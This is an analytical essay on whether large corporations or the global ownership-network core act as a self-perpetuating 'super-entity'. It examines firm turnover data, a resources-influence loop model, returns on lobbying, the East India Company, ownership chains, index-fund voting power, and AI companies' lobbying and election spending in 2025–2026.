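Which count is right depends on what the super-entity is supposed to be. If it is an agent, a takeover usually ends it, because its board and procedures no longer decide anything. When PepsiCo bought Quaker Oats, the brand survived but the company stopped making its own decisions. If the super-entity is a pool of resources, a merger makes it bigger, but a pool that passes from one set of directors to another has no goals of its own. To fit both descriptions, the same acquirers would have to stay among the largest companies, so turnover in that group matters most.

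Ma and colleagues compared the 388 largest American industrial companies of 1955 with those of 2018. Only 21% were still on the list. Foreign companies had bought 22%, and companies on the 2018 list had absorbed another 21%. Counting this last group as survivors overstates persistence, because some were sold in distress, as when U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy. Clorox, Harley-Davidson and Xerox were all old companies by 2018, but none had been near the top in 1955. Ma and colleagues' model produced about as much turnover as the real lists when they added ordinary random shocks to companies' productivity.

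*Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* (Faccio and McConnell, 2025) identifies the 20 largest companies in each of 60 countries around 1910 and finds that 13.6% were still among their country's top 20 in 2018. Of the companies in the top 20 in 2000, 43.8% were still there in 2018.

The table converts these results into half-lives, on the assumption that companies drop out at a constant rate.

| Study | Group | Period | Share remaining | Implied half-life |
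|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and Gao | Top fifth of listed US companies | Any 5 years | About 70% | 10 years |
| Faccio and McConnell | Top 20 in each country | 2000–2018 | 43.8% | 15 years |
| Ma and colleagues | Largest US industrials | 1955–2018 | 21% | 28 years |
| Ma and colleagues, counting acquirers | Largest US industrials | 1955–2018 | 42% | 50 years |
| Faccio and McConnell | Top 20 in each country | About 1910–2018 | 13.6% | 38 years |

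The very largest companies last longer than ordinary listed companies. They do not need special power to do so, because a company far above the cut-off for a top-20 list would have to have many bad years to fall below it.

The leaders have not become harder to dislodge either. Frank and Gao found that the exit rate in the top fifth has stayed at roughly 30% every five years since the 1970s. Van Esbroeck found that turnover among the largest companies has risen in the United States since 1950 and stayed fairly stable in Belgium for almost two centuries. Frank and Gao also found that far fewer new companies have joined the stock market since 2000. This trend points the other way, but they attribute it mainly to the cost of going public and easier private finance.

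### A loop between resources and influence

A small model makes the loop between resources and influence precise. Let R be a company's resources and I its influence. Each year the company loses a fraction e of its resources to rivals, wear and ageing products, and it gains b for every unit of influence it has. It also loses a fraction d of its influence, as allies retire and favours lapse, and gains a for every unit of resources. The yearly rates of change are:

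dR/dt = bI − eR

dI/dt = aR − dI

A unit of resources lasts 1/e years on average and brings in a units of influence per year, or a/e in total. A unit of influence lasts 1/d years on average and brings in b units of resources per year, or b/d in total. One trip around the loop therefore turns one unit of resources into ab/(ed) units. This ratio is the loop gain, and the loop sustains itself only if ab exceeds ed.

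Over time, resources and influence settle into growing or shrinking together at the rate

g = ½[−(e + d) + √((e − d)² + 4ab)]

Suppose e = 0.05, d = 0.10 and a = 0.05. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| b | e | Loop gain | Long-run change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.8 | shrinks about 0.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5 | grows about 1.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.33 | grows about 0.7% |

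The last row shows that influence can sustain a loop without making a company more profitable. Here each unit of influence brings in no more than in the first row, but the company loses its resources more slowly, perhaps because a tariff keeps out foreign rivals. Studies that look only for higher profits would miss this.

Influence can do harm even when the loop gain is below 1. Suppose the company in the first row also has a steady income from ordinary sales. It ends up with five times the resources that income would support without influence, because the returns add up as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which approaches 5. Such a company owes most of its size to influence, but its size is stable, and it would dwindle if its customers left. Saying that a company has a gain of 1.5 is a much stronger claim, because that company would keep growing on influence alone. Few people who complain about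 corporate lobbying have that in mind.

Even a self-sustaining loop may not lead to dominance. If the economy grows by 2% a year and a company's loop grows by 1.5%, the company's share of the economy shrinks. The coefficients will also change. The first import quota a company obtains may double its profits while the tenth adds almost nothing, and rivals and voters start to object as its influence becomes more visible. As b falls, the gain falls to 1 and growth stops. Any estimate of loop gain therefore applies only to companies of similar size in the same period.

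### Five tests

Five tests would help to separate a super-entity from a large company that has grown in the ordinary way.

| Test | What ordinary growth predicts | What the super-entity claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence beyond chance | Leaders last about as long as luck and economies of scale allow | Leaders last longer than that and become harder to dislodge |
| A loop shown in both directions | Money and influence go together, but a round trip returns less than it cost | Each raises the other, with a loop gain above 1 |
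| Goals that outlast members and oppose their wishes | New people change the goals, or keep them because they share them | The goals survive the replacement of everyone, even when members want something else |
| Resistance to correction | The company contests a new rule, then adapts, and the change lasts | The old course returns although people with authority have tried to end it |
| Running without people | Operations stop soon after the staff leave | The system continues to operate, renew itself and pursue its goals |

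Persistence is easy to misjudge, because luck produces long leads. If two shops compete for ten years, chance decides who gains on the other each year, and the gains add up, Denrell and colleagues point out that the most likely outcome is that one shop leads the whole time. Most people would expect the lead to change hands often, but a shop that gets ahead early falls behind only after an equal run of bad luck. The probability that one shop always leads is about 35%, compared with 6% for an even split of five years each.

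Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, tested American companies from 1965 to 2008 against a benchmark of this kind, in which a company's rank next year depends only on its rank this year and on chance. They found more lasting high performers than the benchmark would generate, but also enough lucky ones to fool many observers. Good management or a valuable patent would also produce lasting high performance, so a company has to pass this test to count as a super-entity, but passing it is only weak evidence that the company is one.

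A well-run company may have both money and friends in government without either causing the other. To show that resources and influence reinforce each other, researchers would need to study how companies' resources changed after an outside event altered their influence, and how their influence changed after an outside event altered their resources.

Faccio and McConnell have evidence of the first kind. They counted a company as connected if an officer, director or large shareholder sat in parliament or in government. From 2000 to 2018, connected companies were more than twice as likely as others to stay in their country's top 20, though they were no more profitable or productive. Over the longer period, connections protected companies mainly in countries that restricted both foreign trade and flows of capital. In Italy, laws and decrees of 1943 and 1944 cut companies' ties to the fallen fascist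 regime, and those that lost their connections this way became much more likely to lose their dominant positions.

The Italian case comes close to an experiment, although the war and the fall of the regime changed much else for those companies. It fits the version of the loop in which influence slows a company's losses. The published article, *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms*, says more cautiously that connections "can play a role" where regulations also restrict entry. Evidence for the other direction could come from windfalls, such as a sudden rise in the oil price that enriches only some companies. Researchers would then have to multiply the two effects and compare the product with the losses, which studies of lobbying seldom do.

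The test of goals has two halves because many ordinary groups keep the same goals when their members change. A village cricket club still plays cricket after every founding member has died, because people who dislike cricket do not join. Companies select people in the same way, by hiring those who fit in and promoting those who hit their targets. A researcher would therefore have to follow a company through a complete change of directors, managers and owners, and find out what the new people wanted before they joined and what they want now. The example of three directors whose voting rule approves a project that none of them would choose shows that a single decision can conflict with what every member wants. To count as a super-entity, a company would have to remain in such a conflict for years, with members who knew about it and could not end it by changing the rule.

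A lasting rule change is a better test than a fine of whether a company resists correction, because any profitable company recovers from a fine. In the model, the test would mean lowering a or b, for instance by banning certain donations or removing a tariff, and then watching whether the company settles at a smaller size or finds a way to restore the old conditions. Lawsuits and lobbying against the change would not count as resistance, since small companies and private citizens do the same when a new law hurts them. The test also has to account for how difficult the correction is. If only the collapse of a regime can remove a company's protection, as in Italy, the protection is still within human control, though ordinary politics may not have been able to remove it.

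One test is whether a company can run without people. Large companies need fewer workers for each dollar of output than they once did, but they still need many. Kwon and colleagues report that the top 1% of American employers had 55% of all jobs in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s, far less than the 97% of assets that the top 1% of corporations held. A walkout would stop most large companies within days. Some operations could last longer, and an automated warehouse might fill orders through a weekend with nobody inside. To pass the test, its systems would also have to repair the machines, renew the lease, pay suppliers and decide what to stock next year.

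## How money buys political influence and influence brings money

The loop model requires that money buys influence over lawmakers and officials, and that this influence brings back more money than it cost. In 1914 Louis Brandeis, who soon afterwards joined the US Supreme Court, already suspected the first step, arguing that companies with market power would also seek political power. Zingales added the second step and named the whole process.

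### The Medici vicious circle

The Medici were bankers who came to rule Florence. In what Zingales calls the "Medici vicious circle," money buys political power, which is then used to make more money. The circle starts from market power, the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow.

Market power gives a company the means to influence politics, sometimes without spending any money. Where bribery is illegal, a company can still offer an official a well-paid job later, but the offer is worth little unless the company is likely to survive to honour it. Zingales argues that during the financial crisis a hint of a future job at JPMorgan Chase was credible, while a hint from Citigroup was not, because Citigroup might have failed. A company with few rivals is likely to survive. It may also be one of the few employers of specialists such as nuclear engineers, so a regulator trained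 in that field has good reason not to offend it.

Market power also gives the company more reason to seek influence, because it has more to lose. Politicians may want to tax its profits or give its position to someone else. Doing so causes very little harm to the economy when the position rests on luck or on having been first, as with a stock exchange that traders use because other traders use it.

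Political influence brings money because laws and contracts never settle every case in advance. Someone has to decide whether a newcomer gets a licence or how strictly to enforce a safety rule. A company that can sway those decisions can keep rivals out, which adds to its market power and gives it more money to spend on influence.

Most companies lose their market advantage before they can use political influence to protect it. The video rental chain Blockbuster built a network of shops that rivals found hard to match, but it lost that advantage when people began renting films over the internet. Zingales accepts temporary market power because the hope of gaining it drives innovation, but he worries about companies that defend it mainly by lobbying.

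He names five conditions outside the market that determine whether money buys political influence that brings in more money. The first is the main source of political power, which is control of the army and police in most autocracies and the consent of voters in democracies. The second is the state of the media, since a few well-connected families who own a small country's newspapers can censor them as effectively as a government can. The third is campaign finance law, because private donations strengthen business, while public funding strengthens the politicians already in office. The fourth is whether prosecutors and judges are independent of both business and politicians. The fifth is ideology, meaning how close to business the public will let politicians get.

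By his account, the United States once came close to a self-reinforcing cycle in which money bought political influence and influence brought in more money. Legal campaign spending peaked, relative to the size of the economy, at the end of the nineteenth century. Congress then banned direct corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened competition law in 1914 and broke up banking and utility groups in the 1930s. Elected governments prevented the cycle from taking hold, but it took four decades of reform.

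### The East India Company

Zingales's most extreme case is the East India Company. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly on trade with the East, and the company kept some form of monopoly for 233 years.

The loop between money and political influence is easiest to see in the East India Company around 1700. In 1698 the government, short of money, borrowed £2 million at 8% and gave the lenders a charter to compete in the same trade. Some of the old company's shareholders bought enough shares in the new one to force a merger, which Parliament completed in 1708. The merged company had lent the Treasury £3.2 million in total, and in exchange it got the monopoly back, supposedly for a few years. It lent another £1 million in the 1740s. Whenever the monopoly was due to expire, Zingales writes, the company lobbied and paid bribes to extend it. The company used its monopoly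 profits to fund the loans and bribes that kept the monopoly in place.

By 1764 the East India Company effectively ruled Bengal and no longer needed political favours there. It took over the grain trade and forbade local dealers to keep reserves of rice. Drought struck in 1769, and a year later the company raised its already heavy land tax. Zingales estimates that the famine killed one in three Bengalis, more than 10 million people.

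Parliament dismantled the East India Company in stages. It never renewed the charter for more than twenty years at a time, and the charters of 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853 each reduced the company's privileges, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The 1813 charter ended its monopoly on most goods and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all its territories. The 1833 charter ended its last monopoly, on tea from China, and gave a government body, the Board of Control, full authority over the company. After the rebellion in northern India, an act of 1858 transferred its powers of government to a department of state. According to the Qatar Digital Library, the company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874, after Parliament compensated its shareholders.

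The loop between money and influence sustained itself for over a century because the state needed to borrow. Parliament could have refused at each renewal, but until the 1790s it lacked a strong enough reason, and much of the pressure that finally moved it came from other merchants who wanted the trade for themselves. People in Bengal had no say at any stage. The company is therefore a case of concentrated power rather than lost control. That power outlived the company because the Crown kept the territory.

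### What mergers do to lobbying

The best test of whether market power leads modern companies to spend on politics is *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024). It examines mergers among American companies from 1999 to 2017, because a merger changes market power suddenly, while most other things about the companies change slowly.

They expect more lobbying after a merger because competition takes away much of what companies gain from it. In a market with two companies, let D be the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost of making a unit. A rule that hampers outside rivals raises what customers will pay by R. If the two companies compete, their joint profit is 2(D + R)²/9. If they merge, it is (D + R)²/4. With D at 10, a rule that raises R from 0 to 1 adds 4.7 to the competitors' joint profit and 5.25 to the merged company's, so the merged company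 would pay more for it. In the full model, officials also charge more for rules that do more harm. If the weight they put on that harm is 1, the merger raises R from 8 to 10 and total lobbying payments from 32 to 50.

To test this, Cowgill and colleagues treated companies that would eventually merge as a single unit from the start, adding up their lobbying before the merger so that combining two budgets would not look like an increase. They then used two research designs.

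The first design compares the change in each unit's lobbying after its merger with the change at companies that did not merge at the time, adjusting for revenue, industry trends and the election calendar. A merger raised lobbying spending by about $70,000 per half-year. The weakness is that an event the design does not account for, such as a new foreign competitor, might push companies both to merge and to lobby more.

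The second design avoids part of this problem by using the fact that mergers come in waves that hit some industries harder than others. Cowgill and colleagues predicted each company's mergers from its initial mix of industries and the number of mergers in those industries, and used only those predictions to estimate the effect. They found a rise of about $140,000 to $180,000 per half-year, perhaps because the companies that merge during waves tend to be large.

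The paper puts the overall rise at 15% to 35% of what merging companies spend, but the same dollar amounts are 21% to 54% of the $334,000 average in its table. Cowgill and colleagues call the dollar amounts annual in a summary for a Harvard Law School website, but the paper's tables cover half-year periods, so the yearly rise is roughly $140,000 to $360,000.

The evidence counted against two other explanations. Lobbying did not rise in the six months before a merger, which it would have if companies were mainly trying to get the deal approved. Managers also did not spend more of their calls with investors on political risk after the merger, which they might have if it had made the company a target. The increase in lobbying after a merger was larger when the partners were large or came from the same industry, which fits the theory. It also tended to last, because companies that had set up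 their own lobbying teams went on lobbying in 87% of the half-years that followed.

These amounts are still small. The merging companies took in about $3 billion per half-year on average and spent $334,000 on lobbying, or about one cent for every $100. A merger added between 0.2 and 0.6 cents to that. The results also describe spending, which is only a stand-in for influence. Cowgill and colleagues call them "far from conclusive" and note that McCarty and Shahshahani had earlier found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

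### What influence brings in

Estimates of the return companies get on political spending range from zero to 22,000%, depending heavily on the method.

The highest estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a 2004 tax break, when Congress let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35% for a limited time. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz found that companies that lobbied for the provision saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying. This calculation assumes that lobbying produced the entire tax break, but Congress might have passed it with half the lobbying, and companies that had not lobbied could use it too.

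John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied universities' lobbying for earmarks, which are grants that Congress directs to a named recipient. They corrected for the likelihood that universities lobby more when they expect to get more. A university whose senator sat on the committee that handles spending bills got an average of $11 to $17 for each dollar of lobbying, and one whose representative sat on the equivalent House committee got $20 to $36. Other universities got no reliable return. De Figueiredo and Silverman could not rule out that universities kept lobbying until an extra dollar brought back only about a dollar.

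The economist Karam Kang studied energy bills in Congress and found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law only slightly. The policies were worth so much to the companies that the average return on lobbying was still above 130%. This may be the most believable of the positive results, since it explains how lobbying can pay well even though it usually fails.

Campaign contributions bring companies a smaller return. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies that had donated to narrow winners with companies that had donated to narrow losers. Chance more or less decides such close elections, so a difference in share prices afterwards would measure the value of having backed the winner. They found no detectable gain for the winners' donors.

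Access may be worth more than donations. Zingales cites Brown and Huang, who found that a company's share price rose by an extra 1% in the two months after one of its executives visited the White House. He also cites Lambert, who found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Ferracuti, Michaely and Wellman found in *Political Activism and Market Power* (2025) that politically active companies gain lasting market power when government policy is unusually uncertain. Uncertainty is a useful test because it makes it more useful to know what officials will do next. However, companies that lobby are mostly large, and large companies may cope better with uncertainty for other reasons.

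Influence of this kind can protect a company without raising its profits, as with Faccio and McConnell's connected companies.

### Why companies spend so little

If lobbying returned $220 for each dollar, companies should spend more on it until the return fell, but they do not. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and it still holds. In 2014 Google had revenue of $80 billion and spent $16 million on lobbying, or two cents for every $100 of revenue.

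Companies probably don't lobby more partly because the high returns are averages. A first meeting with a senator may be worth a great deal and the twentieth nothing. Each company would also benefit from lobbying by others in its industry, so it has less reason to lobby itself. And a company that has never lobbied must first hire people with the right contacts, which helps explain why 84% of the companies in the merger study never lobbied.

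Zingales thinks that low corporate spending on politics can be a sign of strength. He argues that the public interest is so badly organised that companies can beat it cheaply, and that nobody would measure the Mafia's power by the size of its bribes. He would judge corporate power by results, and his example is the copyright on Mickey Mouse, which Congress kept extending whenever it was about to expire. The example is now weaker, because Congress did not extend the term again and the earliest Mickey Mouse films entered the public domain on 1 January 2024. Judging by results is also prone to bias, because people remember the laws that companies got and forget the ones they failed to get.

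Gratton and Lee (2026), in *Market Power Is Power*, offer a theory in which a company escapes regulation without buying any influence. Voters cannot bind themselves to regulate in future, so a company can make irreversible investments that change what voters will want later. For example, a chemical company might build its only plant in a small town, using a process that pollutes the river. Before construction, voters would have insisted on a cleaner process, but once half the town's workers depend on the plant, voters will not support a ban that would close it. The model implies that a company's power to avoid rules coincides with its market power, and that limits on lobbying and donations would do little to reduce it. Gratton and Lee favour institutions that can commit to rules in advance, such as independent oversight of industry standards. If they are right, studies of lobbying money miss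 a large part of how economic and political power reinforce each other.

### AI companies in Washington, 2025–2026

Money and political stakes have both grown quickly in the AI industry. Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

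Newer companies spend less but are catching up. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to different accounting methods. Nvidia's yearly lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

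Anthropic reported $2.11 million in lobbying spending for the quarter, and OpenAI reported $1.53 million. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* puts their revenue for that quarter at $17 billion and $10 billion respectively. Anthropic therefore spent 1.2 cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue and OpenAI 1.5 cents, much the same as the ordinary merging companies of 1999 to 2017. Anthropic's revenue from customers grew first, from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its lobbying grew afterward.

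Election spending was much larger. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The industry was therefore partly spending against itself, which makes it hard to treat as a single agent.

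Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million for him. Leading the Future also backed 48 candidates for Congress. When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 had won and two races were undecided. Many of the 48 were in safe seats, which makes this record look better than it was. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the direct spending by the Leading the Future and Public First networks had gone to contested general election races.

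AI super PACs' biggest general election bet was more than $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans the super PACs supported lost. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship but publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including some who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California. After the Bores race, protests from OpenAI's employees led Brockman to drop a planned second donation of $25 million. Earlier, AI companies had failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

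Blocking a law is easier than passing one, and the industry's greatest advantage is that nothing changes unless Congress acts. A federal bill must pass both chambers and in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. The American Action Forum, a nonprofit that POGO cites, counted at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, instead made voluntary commitments at the White House, which President Trump called morally binding. It is unknown whether lobbying brought about that outcome, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without it.

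### How large is the loop gain?

A rough estimate of the gain is s × r, where s is the share of each extra dollar of income that a company spends on lobbying and r is the income that a dollar of lobbying brings back. One trip around the loop multiplies a dollar by this amount.

If lobbying rises in line with revenue, s is about 0.00011, based on the merger study's averages. Even with r at 220, the tax break figure, the gain is only 0.02. The gain would reach 1 only if each lobbying dollar returned about $9,000. Kang's return of 130%, or $2.30 back for each dollar, gives a gain of 0.0003.

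The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that companies set their lobbying budgets by sales. They may set them by profit instead, and a tax break adds to profit without adding to sales. In that case, s is ten times larger for a company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, and the 2004 tax break gives a gain of about 0.2. If a benefit that large came back every year for five years, and lobbying had caused all of it, the gain would pass 1. A self-sustaining loop is therefore most likely under long-lasting protection, such as the East India Company's renewable monopoly.

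No study has measured, for the same companies, both how much influence their money buys and how much money that influence brings back. Lobbying filings also miss influence that works through job offers or a town's dependence on a plant. If these unreported channels pushed the gain above 1 for large companies in general, so that each round of influence and money produced a larger one, those companies should have tightened their hold on the top places over the decades, but exit rates from the top fifth of American companies have not fallen since the 1970s. The measured links fit a weaker loop, in which political spending pays for itself, sometimes many times over, and helps large companies keep what they have, while most of their growth still has to come from selling things.

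## How ownership ties concentrate control over companies

A company can also gain power by buying shares in other companies, because shares usually carry votes and the votes elect the directors. Someone who owns 51% of a company can choose its board. If that company owns 51% of another, the same person in effect chooses both boards but is entitled to only 26% of the second company's profits (51% of 51%). After five such links, the person is entitled to 3.5% of the last company's profits but still in effect chooses its board. Around 2004, the Italian businessman Marco Tronchetti Provera held control of Telecom Italia through a chain of companies in which each euro his family had invested controlled more than 26 euros of market value, according to *The Architecture of Power* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2019).

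### Mapping the shareholdings of 2007

Vitali and colleagues studied how far such chains reach across the world economy. They used Orbis, a commercial database that in 2007 listed about 37 million companies and people and 13 million shareholdings. They defined a transnational corporation as one that held at least a 10% stake in companies in more than one country, and found 43,060 of them after leaving out subsidiaries of listed groups. They then followed the shareholdings from each one down to everything it owned and up to everyone who owned it. The resulting network had 600,508 members and about a million ownership ties.

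Most of the separate clusters in this network are tiny. The largest contains three quarters of the network's members, and its transnational corporations earn 94% of all transnationals' revenue. At its centre is a core of 1,318 companies, each of which owns part of every other, directly or through intermediaries. Core companies together hold about three quarters of one another's shares. The core also owns shares in a much larger group of companies, which earn 60% of all transnationals' revenue but own no shares in the core.

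Vitali and colleagues measured a shareholder's control by the revenue of the transnationals it controls, directly or through a chain. Walmart was among the largest companies by revenue but had no control on this measure, because it held no shares in other transnationals. The top 737 shareholders, 0.6% of the total, had 80% of all control. Among them were the 147 transnationals in the core that make up the "super-entity", which held 38% of all control.

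### Why loops need correcting

A chain of ownership is harder to trace when it loops back to its starting point. Suppose companies A and B each own half of the other, Xenia owns the other half of A, and Yusuf owns the other half of B. Because A owns half of B, Xenia's half of A gives her a quarter of B. Because B owns half of A, that quarter gives her another eighth of A, which gives her another sixteenth of B, and so on.

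Xenia's share of A = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

Xenia's share of B = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

Yusuf has one third of A and two thirds of B, so between them the two people own everything.

Adding up control along chains of ownership overstates it when companies own shares in each other. If A and B each have revenue of 100 and own half of each other, the calculation first counts 50 for A's half of B. Because B owns half of A, it then adds 25 for a quarter of A itself, 12.5 for a further slice of B, and so on up to 100. A then appears to control as much revenue as B has, though it owns only half of B. Vitali and colleagues corrected this by removing, for each company they measured, everyone else's holdings in that company. Without B's stake in A, the chain stops after one step and A's control is 50.

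Vitali and colleagues made a separate correction to the control attributed to outside shareholders. In a six-company example in the paper's appendix, one shareholder owns a tenth of a single core company, and the core companies own all the remaining shares in one another. Every chain of ownership therefore ends with that shareholder, so the calculation gives that shareholder complete control of the other five companies. This is correct for dividends, because no other outsider is entitled to any, but absurd for votes, because a tenth of one company cannot outvote the other nine tenths. The correction credits the shareholder with only a tenth of that company's value, including the value of what it controls, which reduces the shareholder's control from 5 units to 0.5. This is sensible, but it moves control from outside owners to the core companies, so some of the core's dominance comes from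 this choice.

### From shares to control

A list of shareholdings doesn't directly show who controls a company, because a 20% stake may be decisive in one company and useless in another. Vitali and colleagues tried three rules for estimating control from shareholdings. Suppose a company has one recorded shareholder with 20% and ten with 2% each.

| Rule | How it works | Control of the 20% shareholder | Core companies among the top holders | Their share of all control |
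|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Control equals the stake | 20% | 151 | 40% |
| Threshold | More than half gives full control, anything less gives none | 0% | 147 | 38% |
| Relative | Stakes are squared and compared with one another | 91% | 122 | 37% |

The rules give very different results for individual companies but nearly the same results for the core. However, none of them accounts for alliances or combines a shareholder's own votes with those of a company it controls.

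Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, used a simulation to measure shareholders' power. In each round, shareholders join a coalition in random order, and the one whose votes take the coalition past half controls the company. A shareholder's power is the fraction of rounds in which it gains control. Suppose B owns 40% of company A, while C and D own 30% each. Any two of them make a majority, so each has a power of one third. Now suppose D is a company owned half by C and half by E. C controls D in half the rounds, and then has 60% of A's votes. In the other rounds, E controls D, and C has a one-in-three chance of controlling A. C's power over A is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, while B, the largest direct shareholder, drops to 1/6.

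The simulation was run on 2016 data covering 49 million companies. BlackRock, the largest fund manager, ranked first by direct shareholdings but 31,340th once the simulation followed ownership upwards, because BlackRock has shareholders too. Its largest shareholder was the American bank PNC, with 21%. China's government ranked first in the simulation, and seven of the top twenty were governments. Even under the 2011 threshold rule, BlackRock ranked only 882nd among ultimate owners in the 2016 data.

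These rankings show that the identity of the most powerful shareholders depends heavily on how researchers translate shares into control. The finding that control is concentrated is more reliable than any list of who holds it. The rankings do not show that BlackRock is weak. PNC's stake gave PNC a say in choosing BlackRock's directors, which is very different from deciding how BlackRock votes the shares it manages for other people.

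### Holding shares for other people

The German sociologist Michael Faust makes a more basic objection in *"Global Corporate Control"?* (Faust, 2014), which points out that large banks own very few shares in industrial companies on their own account. Among Germany's 100 largest companies, cases of banks or insurers holding such stakes fell from 76 in 1996 to 11 in 2008. The banks rank so high in the 2007 network because they own fund managers. The shares in those funds belong to the clients, even if the parent bank fails, and a separate custodian bank holds them. The parent bank earns fees but does not share in the gains.

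Barclays, first in the 2007 ranking, owed much of its position to its fund management arm. BlackRock bought that business in 2009 and went straight to first place in Glattfelder and Battiston's yearly rankings. Some companies on the 2007 list have even less to do with control, such as the Depository Trust Company, in 39th place, which holds shares in custody for American banks and brokers.

Faust also doubts that the banks coordinate. A bank's fund managers may want to limit bankers' bonuses, while the bank itself would rather keep them. His research found no sign that all the funds of one bank or insurer form a common will, let alone the funds of 147 companies. And in Germany, employees elect some supervisory board members at large companies, which limits what any shareholder can demand.

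Vitali and colleagues had anticipated part of this. A fund with a few percent of a company can press for job cuts in private, without a vote or any plan to keep the shares for long, and it can do the same in every company it holds. That would be real power whoever owns the money, but it would belong to particular fund managers and gives no reason to treat the core as a unit.

### What the financial crisis did to the core

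Glattfelder and Battiston repeated the analysis for each year from 2007 to 2012, using the whole Orbis database instead of only the part connected to transnationals. They traced every chain of ownership without letting it pass through the same company twice. They also redefined the super-entity as the top 5% of core companies by influence, which gave it between 101 and 150 members a year. Together, these companies could influence 19.7% of all revenue in the network in 2007 and 16.0% in 2012. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 38% because the measure and the network are different.

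Glattfelder and Battiston stress how stable the structure was. The core lost more than a quarter of its members between 2008 and 2009, yet its share of influence hardly changed afterwards. Individual members were less secure. Seventy companies were in the super-entity in all six years, which is 48% of the 146 that were there in 2007. The five-year figure for the largest fifth of listed American companies is about 70%. The comparison is rough because the seventy exclude any company that dropped out for even one year, and because these were years of crisis. But there is no sign that belonging to the core protected companies. Lehman Brothers, 34th in the 2007 ranking, went bankrupt in September 2008, and Merrill Lynch, 10th, had to sell itself to Bank of America.

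A lasting structure with changing members need not be planned, as Krause, Peixoto and Bornholdt (2013) showed in *Spontaneous Centralization of Control in a Network of Company Ownerships*. In their simulated economy, companies buy and sell shares in one another at random and tend to keep the trades that increase their control. Companies with more control have more buying power, so they get larger stakes. From a random starting network, a small core emerged whose members owned much of one another and, indirectly, over half of all the companies. No company was trying to create this core or had information about the network as a whole.

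The model reproduces the concentration of the real network but not the wide spread in how many companies each shareholder owns. It also assumes that control over companies brings the money to buy more, while fund managers mostly buy with savers' money. Even so, given the model, a tight core alone does not imply that its members share a purpose. Krause and colleagues conclude that rules against collusion may do little about such a core, and that limits on indirect control look more promising.

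A group agent needs a procedure by which its members decide, and nobody has identified one for the core of the 2007 ownership network. The core therefore doesn't seem to act as an agent, although a smaller group within it could use the ownership structure if its members agreed on what to do.

### Three managers with a quarter of the votes

The best candidates for such a group are now the three largest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500. If combined, the three would have been the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies in 2015, according to earlier research cited by Mizuno and colleagues, although a single manager's stake rarely exceeded 10%. In 2016, BlackRock held 6.3% of JPMorgan Chase, Vanguard 5.3% and State Street 4.2%.

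The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the average combined stake of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in S&P 500 companies had risen from about 5% in 1998 to about 20% in 2017. The three managers cast about 25% of the votes, because many other shareholders don't vote. Index funds have grown since, so both figures are probably higher now. If all three managers oppose a proposal, its supporters need about two thirds of the remaining votes to pass it. The managers have less influence at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes.

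Index managers cannot sell their shares in a company they dislike as long as it stays in the index. Faust thinks this makes them weak, because they cannot threaten to sell and therefore take little interest in a company's strategy. But Glattfelder and Battiston conclude that an owner who cannot sell has to use its votes. They cite BlackRock pressing oil companies such as ExxonMobil to assess the risks they face from climate policy.

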